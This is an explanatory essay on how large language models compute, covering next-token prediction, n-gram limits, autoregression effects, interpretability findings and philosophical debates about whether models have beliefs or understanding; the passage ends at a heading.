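In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming studied how people's beliefs about a model's mind relate to their trust in its advice. The 410 participants rated a model's mental capacities, then made decisions that they could revise after receiving its advice. Those who attributed more intelligence to the model took more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience, such as emotions, tended to take less.

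This may help explain why the companion video had no overall effect on reliance. The video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities, and if one raises trust while the other lowers it, the effects could cancel out. People who had seen the companion video in Chen and colleagues' first experiment also reported less trust in what models produce than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). The explanation remains a guess, because Colombatto and colleagues measured a correlation and did not change people's beliefs. But together the two studies suggest that making a model seem more human does not always make people defer to it.

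### A short explanation

A good short explanation should include both the loop that produces text one word at a time and the role of chance, because together they explain why the same question can get different answers. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) does this with a film script in which the AI's reply has been torn off. A machine that predicts the next word can fill in a reply if someone repeatedly adds its prediction to the script and feeds the script back in. This example is easy to remember and matches what a chatbot program does, but it doesn't explain how the machine makes its predictions.

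An explanation of transformers for non-specialists has to say that attention mixes information from the text at hand, or readers may imagine a search of the Web. It should describe the network, not the words, as doing the computation. It also needs to mention training and say that researchers don't fully know what training has produced. Otherwise, readers may take "it predicts the next word" as a complete account of how the network makes the prediction.

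Since people easily overrate their understanding, it helps to follow the explanation with a question they could get wrong. One such question is whether changing the last word of a prompt changes what the network computes at the first word. It does not, and a reader can work that out from the following 122 words:

> A language model takes a text and gives each token (usually a word or part of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model represents each token in the text as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention adds to each list a weighted mix of information from that token and earlier ones, and then a second step transforms each list separately. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that control these steps, first by improving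 predictions of existing text and then by rewarding good answers. Researchers can follow every calculation but understand only part of what the model has learned.

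## Whether "it predicts the next word" is an adequate description

"It just predicts the next word" can mean that developers trained a language model to predict tokens, that the model outputs one token at a time, or that it uses only statistics about which words follow which. People who call a chatbot autocomplete often mean all three. The claim about output is true, and the claim about training is true of pretraining but not of everything that follows it. Neither implies that the model uses only word statistics.

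### Training, output and what happens in between

Producing text one token at a time puts no limit on the computation behind each token. A chess program also outputs one move at a time, whether it copies the move from a book of openings or searches millions of positions first. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model as estimating the probability of a whole sequence of tokens, and any such probability splits into next-token steps:

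$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The equation holds for any process that produces text, including a person writing a letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs one token at a time even when it has a rhyme ready at the start of the line.

The pretraining loss doesn't specify a method for predicting the next word. A model that has stored "17 + 28 = 45" and a model that can add may get the same loss on that line, but they differ on sums that neither has seen.

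Post-training by reward changes the objective itself. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for a whole answer *y*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training raises the average reward:

$$J = \sum_y P(y \mid \text{prompt})\, r(y)$$

Suppose 80% of the web pages that discuss a puzzle give the same wrong answer. A perfect next-token predictor would give that answer a probability of 0.8, because that is how often it comes next, while a model that earned the highest possible reward for correct answers would give it zero. The second model still outputs a probability for every token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how often each token comes next in existing text.

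### The deflationary case

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which became the best-known name for the deflationary view. They described a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes this description but says current models are "surely more than" parrots.

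*against llm reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects similar descriptions, such as pattern matching, rephrasing the web and retrieving answers from a giant look-up table. It quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sees the underlying problem as "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He thinks newer models improve mainly because they have more data about how people use words, and that they remain easy to break. According to the post, "pattern matching" is partly right. An induction head does match patterns, but it works even on sequences of random tokens that no training text contains.

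In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a model is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast body of public text. The model replies "Neil Armstrong". It does the same thing when it completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", even though that reply is a fact about a novel rather than about the Moon. Shanahan therefore distinguished knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

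Shanahan's objection was that a model by itself cannot check its words against anything outside it, whereas a person who has doubts about Burundi can look at a map. The objection does not depend on how simple the computation is. Shanahan allowed that training might produce elaborate mechanisms, and he rejected the idea that a model cuts and pastes fragments of its training text.

Shanahan found reasoning harder to judge, because an inference can be valid whatever its subject, so a system needs no contact with the world to make one. But he saw no guarantee that completing patterns would lead from true premises to true conclusions. He wrote that we could fully trust the arguments of a model on its own only if we reverse-engineered it and found a mechanism whose steps follow the logic of the problem.

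He also thought that training on human ratings changes little, and that the result still models the distribution of human language, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed" towards text that raters like. This is plausible for his example, a model that learns to describe a controversial politician in neutral terms, but less so when the reward depends on whether a proof or program is correct, because the best answer may be unlike anything people have written.

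*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects a reading of Shanahan's earlier paper in which a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He wishes he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He asks when the word "belief" fits without caveats. It fits a passive model badly, a chatbot somewhat better, and a system that can see images, run code or control a robot better still. In his example, a simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. By this standard, an agent that runs a test, finds that its program fails and changes its plan is closer to having beliefs than a chatbot that only talks, even if both use the same network.

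### Why counting word sequences fails on new prompts

The claim that a model contains only word statistics is most precise when it refers to n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. Consider a model that learns from this text:

> Ann fed the cat. Ben fed the dog. Ann fed the dog.

A three-word model estimates each probability by counting:

$$P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3)}{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}$$

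The model gives "cat" a probability of 1/3 and "dog" 2/3 after "fed the". But for the prompt "Ben walked the", both counts are zero, because "walked the" never occurs in the text. The model can fall back on the counts for "the" alone, which again give 1/3 and 2/3, but these counts don't take into account "walked", which should make "dog" much more likely than "cat".

More text would fix this case but not the general problem. Even if only 20 tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, plausible 20-token texts. The 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B can contain at most one in seven trillion of them. A model that only counts would almost always have to ignore most of the prompt.

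Storing complete replies is even less practical. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up its reply to every possible conversation in a table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Choi says a system memorises if its description must grow with the number of answers it can give, and knows a subject if a description of fixed size covers ever more answers.

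A model that handles long, new prompts well must therefore contain procedures that work for many inputs. The counting argument doesn't show whether these are general rules or many rough shortcuts. It also doesn't refute the claim that the model has only statistics, if "statistics" means any probability distribution over text. By that definition, the claim is true even of a model that proves theorems, and it would be true of a human author if we could write down the probability of each next word.

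### Embers of autoregression

The training objective does affect what models get right and wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the previous ones.) One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

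Their explanation relies on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "building a bridge of their". The combined odds then favour "own" by 100 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake, answering "own" when the correct word was "owl". With perfect decoding, the letters would rule out "own", however probable it was in ordinary text.

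GPT-4 also did much better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of similar difficulty:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | alphabetically: 80% | in reverse: 32% |
| Calculate from *x* | (9/5)*x* + 32: 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31: 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful comparison because ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other. In a separate test it spelled 99.9% of the words correctly, so its failures with letters were not simply due to tokens hiding the spelling.

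*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reward to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It was far better than GPT-4, but the gap between probable and improbable messages was no smaller. But the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, although it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. A gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i".

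McCoy and colleagues conclude that we have to consider every kind of training a model has had, not just next-word prediction. Their results come from a model from September 2024, so they don't show how strong these effects are in current models.

The experiments support the claim that next-word training shapes behaviour, but they are evidence against the claim that models rely only on word statistics. GPT-4 could sometimes decode a jumble it had never seen, which a table of word sequences could not do. McCoy and colleagues say they are arguing about which tasks are harder for models, not which are impossible.

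### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings about mechanisms have made the deflationary view increasingly hard to defend. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects.

#### Concepts

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to the bridge's name, indirect descriptions, text in several languages and pictures, and was most active only when the bridge was present. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

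The range of inputs is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge rather than specific words. The intervention shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it does in normal use.

#### The state of the world

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks those facts as they change. The evidence for tracking comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A single move can flip many discs, so the list does not directly show who holds each square. In one test, researchers removed all games with a particular opening from the training data, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

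The researchers then trained small separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Linear probes failed at first, while more complex ones had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when another team trained them to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the decisive test was to alter the model's representation of a disc. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Word statistics would not explain this, because the list of moves had not changed.

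#### Principles

Principled understanding means finding one rule behind many facts. An example is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, as hours on a clock do after 12. On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network did the same on a circle with 113 positions. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with formulas such as

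$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The network then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to separate them clearly. If the angles turn 20 times as fast, the neighbours drop to 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 now scores 0.998. The network combined five speeds, and only the right answer scored high at all of them.

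Early in training, the network got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training penalised large weights, a penalty that favours a compact rule over a large store of answers.

#### Many mechanisms side by side

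A network that only does modular addition is a poor guide to how a chatbot works. Beckmann and Queloz describe a large language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, including word-for-word recall, rough shortcuts and general procedures. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough.

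The general procedure doesn't always determine the model's output. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that followed an argument's form, but other parts of the model responded to its content. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. The cipher results could have a similar explanation if a general decoding procedure competes with a preference for familiar sentences.

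In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated a model's mechanisms for recall from those for reasoning by removing the components that mattered only for a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about trusting models, because a model's success on many tasks does not show whether it used a general principle or many shortcuts. Their evidence is enough to reject the idea that models contain only counts of word sequences. Whether it also shows understanding depends on their definition of the term. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, or the contact with the world that Shanahan emphasises, could accept every experimental result and still deny that models understand.

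### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses several of them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Aaronson reported it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and added a note for readers who hadn't realised that he was using the insult ironically.

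These results refute predictions about what models could not do. As recently as August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) judged models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The results are also hard to explain as stitching together old text, because the Unique Games Conjecture had no known proof to copy. In an earlier test, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any training data, and AI models solved over half of them with varying levels of autonomy.

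But a correct proof does not reveal how the model found it. Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, whatever process produced them. Mathematicians can therefore trust the theorem without trusting the model, but this does not meet Shanahan's demand for a faithful mechanism. A system could also produce many attempts and keep those that pass the checker. Luck alone could not produce proofs this long, so the models must have some effective way of choosing steps, but it could be a mix of general methods and shortcuts.

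The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, had mixed views of the proof. She told Aaronson that it invents a completely new kind of code, a "crazy recursive construction". She also found that many of the paper's citations were irrelevant and that it was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. This is some evidence that a model can do more with the proof than reproduce it, although it is only one exchange.

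Almost nobody understood the October proofs when they came out. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain its ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which may take years. The same standard could apply to a model, in which case finding a proof would be only part of understanding it.

### What would change each side's view

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who promise to reconsider when AI passes some test, then choose a harder one when it does. Both sides can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds.

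Someone who thinks models contain only counts of word sequences should give up that view if a model correctly computes an internal quantity for inputs it has never seen, and changing that quantity changes the output as predicted. Othello-GPT meets both conditions. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is similar evidence from a commercial model. A sceptic can still reasonably ask for this kind of evidence on harder tasks, such as finding a proof.

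Shanahan sets different conditions for reasoning and belief, and a system could meet one without the other. For reasoning, he would want to see a mechanism inside the model that follows the logic of the problem. For belief, he would look for a system that investigates the world and changes what it says and does in response.

Beckmann and Queloz's case would weaken if the same experiments gave equally good results in networks with random weights, or if general procedures turned out to contribute little outside small, specialised networks. The cipher tests are one way to check for the second problem. A model that relies on a single decoding procedure should decode an improbable word such as "owl" as reliably as a more probable one such as "own", and with no more reasoning tokens. The description "it predicts the next word" remains useful for predicting current models' mistakes if they still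 fail on improbable messages, but it has lost much of its practical value if they now decode those messages as reliably as probable ones.

The new proofs allow another test. Researchers could change one assumption of a theorem that a model has proved so that the proof fails at a known step, then ask the model to find that step, identify which later results still hold, and repair the argument if possible. Repeated failure would suggest that the model's success depended on methods too narrow to handle a small change. Success on many such variations would be better evidence than the original proof that the model grasps the principles, especially if researchers could also find a representation of the broken assumption inside the model and show that this representation affected the answer.

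## Which level of description to use

Suppose a text begins "Dr Orvendahl closed the clinic at six" and a few sentences later reaches "When the phone rang, Dr Or". The surname is invented, and we can assume its tokens are "Or", "vend" and "ahl". A language model will usually give "vend" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never appeared in its training data. We can describe this as arithmetic on weights, as an algorithm, as a solution to a prediction problem, or as the model remembering a name.

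### One behaviour, four descriptions

| Description | Prediction | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on weights | The exact probability of "vend", and how it changes as the text gets longer | Change any weight or intermediate number |
| Algorithm: find the last "Or" and copy what came next | The model copies nonsense strings as readily as names | Disable the previous-token head, or replace "vend" in the first sentence |
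| Prediction problem | Copying is strongest in kinds of text where names usually recur | Train on text in which names rarely recur |
| Remembering a name | The model can answer questions about the doctor and accept a correction | Tell the model something new |

Only the arithmetic gives exact numbers. In the simplified induction head from earlier, a match had a scaled attention score of 5, every other token had 0, and full attention to a token added 4 to that token's output score. In a text of 25 tokens, this head gives "vend" a weight of 0.86 and multiplies its odds against a token not in the text by about 31. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 take most of the weight, so "vend" gets 0.13 and the factor drops to 1.7. Someone who knew only the algorithm would not expect the length of the text to matter. But the arithmetic doesn't show which of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters to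 examine, while the algorithm points to particular heads.

The prediction problem explains why copying is worth learning. If a text has introduced Dr Orvendahl, and a later "Dr Or" refers to the same doctor 95% of the time, a model minimises its loss by giving "vend" a probability of about 0.95. This is true of any network, so we can't use it to predict which networks will learn to copy. In the lookup test by Agarwal and colleagues, a transformer succeeded and an LSTM almost always failed.

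If the model remembers the doctor's name, it should also do things that have little to do with repeated tokens, such as correctly answering "Who closed the clinic?", which contains no "Or" to match. It should also switch to Ormsby if the text adds "Correction: her name is Ormsby". A lone induction head would find two earlier cases of "Or" and give both continuations the same weight, so the correction is a good test of whether the model does more than copy. But "remember" also leads to the false prediction that the model will still know the name tomorrow, as a person probably would. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so a new conversation starts without the name unless a program has saved it and puts it back into the text.

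### Marr's levels and where they leak

Ku and colleagues recommend using Marr's three levels together and borrow methods from cognitive science for each. At the computational level, researchers use the training objective to predict which errors a model will make, without needing to know how it produces its answers. For example, when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

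At the algorithmic level, researchers can ask a model how similar two things are, as psychologists ask people. GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of musical notes fell as the notes got further apart, then rose again at an octave. A spiral in which notes an octave apart lie above one another fits such ratings best, and human ratings give the same shape. This is evidence about how the model's knowledge of pitch is organised, but weaker evidence that the network contains a spiral, because a model could have learned from books about music that notes an octave apart sound alike.

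At the implementation level, Ku and colleagues' methods include disabling parts of a network. Their example is the discovery of induction heads, which they describe as necessary for in-context learning, although later experiments found that this depends on how in-context learning is measured. They also warn against relying on circuits alone, because neuroscientists have long struggled to explain complex behaviour from individual neurons, and much of what a network represents may be spread over large populations of units.

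The reason to combine the levels is that each leaves something unexplained that another can explain. The training objective explains why counting to 29 is harder than counting to 30, but not why the difference in accuracy is 80 percentage points rather than 8. To explain the size of the difference, we would have to know how the model counts.

*Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) accepts that the scheme is useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" for language models, because where to draw the line between levels is a choice that must be justified. For example, Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementation level, but "find the last occurrence and copy what came next" is a procedure, which the algorithmic level is supposed to describe.

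Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat computer hardware as the substrate and the transformer's matrix multiplications as the algorithm. They therefore count multiplying a vector by a query matrix as part of the algorithm, whereas Ku and colleagues count it as part of the implementation. Both accounts are right about what happens, but they differ on whether the system they are describing is a network or a computer that runs one.

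The top level has the same trouble. If we take a single head as the system, the problem it solves is copying the token after the last match, which it does using queries and keys. If we take a finished chatbot as the system, predicting text is only part of what training rewarded. Angelou's objection doesn't make the levels useless, but a claim to have found "the algorithm" of a model means little until its author says what counts as an algorithm.

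### Does matching human behaviour reveal the algorithm?

A person who reads the story about the clinic will also say "Orvendahl" when the doctor comes up again, but that is not enough to conclude that people have induction heads. One question in a 2026 exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was how well such behavior supports that conclusion.

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) proposed using language models as model systems for studying human language, roughly as biologists use mice. They argued partly from convergence, the idea that systems that solve the same hard problem tend to end up with similar mechanisms.

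Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, replied with counterexamples. Sharks and dolphins catch similar prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Computer programs can calculate the same Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the previous two) with a loop or by recursion. A loop finds the thirtieth number, 832,040, with 28 additions. A simple recursive program needs 832,039 because it recalculates the earlier numbers each time it uses them. Since the answers are the same, distinguishing the programs requires other evidence, such as how long each one takes.

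Resnik adds that medical researchers use mice to study tumours and ferrets to study influenza because they already know that these animals share the relevant mechanisms with humans. With language models, he thinks, people instead infer human-like mechanisms from human-like performance, which he calls the "argument from amazingness". He asks why we would expect aliens' brains to work like ours if they had learned to converse by reading everything we had written.

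Psycholinguists do have evidence beyond the answers people give, because they measure how long people take to read each word. Readers slow down at unlikely words, and the probabilities from language models predict this well. The usual measure is surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) accept the findings on surprisal and reading but deny that they reveal the mental steps behind reading. Such effects can come only from probabilities in a language model, but they may have other sources in people. Nair and Phillips cite experiments in which surprisal fails to explain how much trouble readers have with sentences whose grammar is misleading. They also recall a 1960s theory that linked a sentence's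 difficulty to the number of grammatical transformations behind it, which is now a cautionary example even though it got some comparisons right.

In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) agree that convergence in theory doesn't guarantee convergence in practice, and that researchers must say which level they are explaining. But they expect more convergence than Resnik does. He thinks language breaks down into very different subproblems, which would give different systems more ways to diverge, while they think people process sound, grammar and meaning in a more unified way. They also point to experiments that found structures from linguistic theory inside language models. They answer the shark analogy by saying that dolphin scientists who suddenly had sharks to probe would learn a great deal about catching prey.

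Dolphins studying a shark would probably learn that an animal can catch prey without echoes, but this is a weaker claim than convergence. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real cause. A model that learns grammar with no built-in grammatical rules is evidence against the claim that learners *must* have such rules, even if children do have them. They argue that to explain how people actually use language, a model would have to take in the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal structure that corresponds to mechanisms in the brain. They think current models fall short of this.

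The critics therefore have the better case on the narrow question of whether matching behaviour establishes a shared algorithm. A match is a reason to look for a shared algorithm, but it does not show that one exists.

### The case for beliefs and goals

Dennett's intentional stance lets us predict a system's behavior without knowing its algorithm. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that it suits language models better than the other two stances. Anyone can use a hammer or an ordinary program by knowing what it is for, but a chatbot replies so much like a person that knowing about its layers or processors is little help in writing a prompt. This is a fair point about convenience, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other stances fail, because McCoy and colleagues used how GPT-4 was trained to predict its errors with ciphers.

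Some philosophers make a stronger claim, called interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. These philosophers hold that there is no further fact about its beliefs and desires to find by inspecting the network.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how attributing intentions to a language model could explain its use of new names. On the opposite view, a model is a cultural technology like a printing press, and its output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the original text. That view works for our example, where "Orvendahl" in the model's output refers to the doctor because the story's author used it that way. It works less well when a model makes up a name for something new, since there is no human usage to inherit. If the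 model intended to name the thing, that would explain how the name refers to it, and for an interpretationist the model has that intention if attributing it explains the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this would not make the model conscious, and that even very simple creatures can have beliefs in this sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions but draw the opposite conclusion. They hold that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. The two papers disagree about what it takes to have an intention.

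Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. On this view, an interpreter compares possible desires by how well they explain what the system does. When asked to explain the moon landing, an early GPT model responded with another request, as if it wanted to continue the text. A chatbot that has been through post-training explains the moon landing, which fits better with wanting to help.

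#### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to connect propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so, to what happens inside the network. He argues that finding a model's features is not enough, because a model in which the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even if we knew the complete proposition, we still wouldn't know whether the model takes it to be true or has it as a goal.

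He therefore proposes a thought logger, a program that would take the computational facts about a model and list its attitudes over time. In our example, it might record that the model judges, with 95% confidence, that the doctor who closed the clinic has the surname Orvendahl. A list of active features could contain "doctor", "clinic" and "surname" without showing how they are related.

Some existing methods do a small part of this. Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to read from a network's activity whether a key was in a chest in a simple story. Feng and colleagues went further by combining probes. One finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. Together they can recover that Greg lives in Italy. The third probe matters because the text would contain the same names and countries whether Greg lived in Italy and Anna in France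 or the other way around.

Chalmers acknowledges that probing is far from a thought logger. To train the probes, researchers have to choose most of the propositions in advance and know whether they are true. Probing works for something like belief, but it is not obvious how to extend it to goals. A model's chain of thought is already in sentences, but it is often incomplete or wrong about what produced the answer. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

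### Mechanisms and roles

Critics of using language models as theories of language compare them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted the positions of the planets but did not explain why they moved. A mechanist can make the same complaint about explanations that cite beliefs and goals. The explanation "It said Orvendahl because it remembered the name" may predict the output without identifying anything that caused it. Suzuki and Sugawara draw on the mechanist tradition in the philosophy of science, which requires an explanation of how something actually works to describe the parts and activities that produce it.

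The previous-token head and the induction head meet this demand in small models, because they are parts with identifiable functions and disabling them changes the result. Nobody has explained in this way why a chatbot accepts a correction in one conversation and resists it in another. A mechanist can say that we don't yet have an explanation of this behavior, and someone who uses the intentional stance can say that we still need to predict it.

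Shanahan has proposed another way to use mental words, which is to describe a chatbot as playing a character and attribute the beliefs and goals to that character. His example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it properly thinks of an object at the start. A model can play the part of such a person, and answer every question consistently, without having chosen an object. If the answers so far fit both a mouse and a hamster, and we generate the final reply several times, the model may reveal a mouse on one run and a hamster on another.

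Here a literal reading leads us to predict, wrongly, that the object will be the same each time, while the role-play view leads to a correct prediction. But models do sometimes settle on something in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme ready before it began the line in some poems, though researchers could not detect one in others. To find out whether a model has chosen an object, researchers would have to look for a representation of it in the network's activity and then try changing that representation.

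The role-play view also allows that a model can do real harm. If a model with access to a computer plays a character who deletes files, it deletes real files.

### Does one description rule out another?

People who hold that a computational description rules out a mental one usually argue from the simplicity of the computation. They say the model is trained only to predict text, so what looks like thought is better explained as remembered patterns. Keller and Eisenmann describe this position as prominent in the debate and attribute it to misconceptions about optimisation, since a simple objective can reward a complicated method.

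William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more careful argument around 1990. If every weight in a network helps to store every fact, they said, then no separate state of the network is the belief that, say, dogs have fur. But ordinary explanations assume that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. The three concluded that if the mind were such a network, there would be no beliefs. Their argument depends on how networks work, and the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that at least some of what a network represents can be a separate cause, even though its weights are shared.

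Chalmers holds that the two kinds of description are compatible. He accepts that an algorithmic description will often predict better, but thinks it can miss what different systems have in common. Two models with entirely different weights may both switch to "Ormsby" after the correction, and "both accepted the correction" describes them equally well even though their arithmetic has almost nothing in common. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own sentences too, so the existence of a mechanism can't show that a speaker has no reasons for what it says. Futrell and Mahowald likewise treat beliefs as real patterns, Dennett's term for regularities that help with prediction even if no single part of the system corresponds to them.

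Shanahan also belongs in this group, because his doubts about whether a chatbot has beliefs concern what it can do in the world rather than how it computes its answers.

It is easy to defend the general claim that a system can be described both by its mechanism and by its beliefs, because nobody thinks a description of neurons shows that people have no beliefs about the weather. But that doesn't show that attributing a particular belief to a particular model describes it well.

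### Where the disagreement is real

#### Is predictive success enough?

An interpretationist accepts the hypothesis provided that it explains the behaviour well. But it is hard to decide what counts as explaining it well, as tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs illustrate. In a classic test, someone finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many new problems of this kind as six-year-olds do.

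Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person would trust the label. These errors seem to refute the claim that it understood false beliefs, but later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what the change implied, such as that the person could see the popcorn. Perhaps the model could reason about beliefs but didn't know what follows from a bag being transparent.

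Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show a weakness of the method, which is that when a prediction fails, an interpreter can keep the original belief and blame a different one. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence if the interpreter states the whole set of beliefs before the test.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that experiments with prompts can meet this standard. They distinguish searching for a prompt that works from varying a prompt systematically to test a claim. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could decode messages in a shift cipher but had trouble encoding them. A person who knows the cipher can do both, so the claim that GPT-4 knows the cipher implied that it could too, and this prediction failed. They think such work complements mechanistic research, and say that interpretability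 has mostly confirmed ideas people already had.

Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, is a harder case for interpretationists. Its behaviour would justify attributing as many beliefs to it as to a person. Interpretationists must either accept that it has those beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works internally. Nobody could build such a machine, so the case matters more for the definition of belief than for any real model.

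#### Must internal states match the beliefs?

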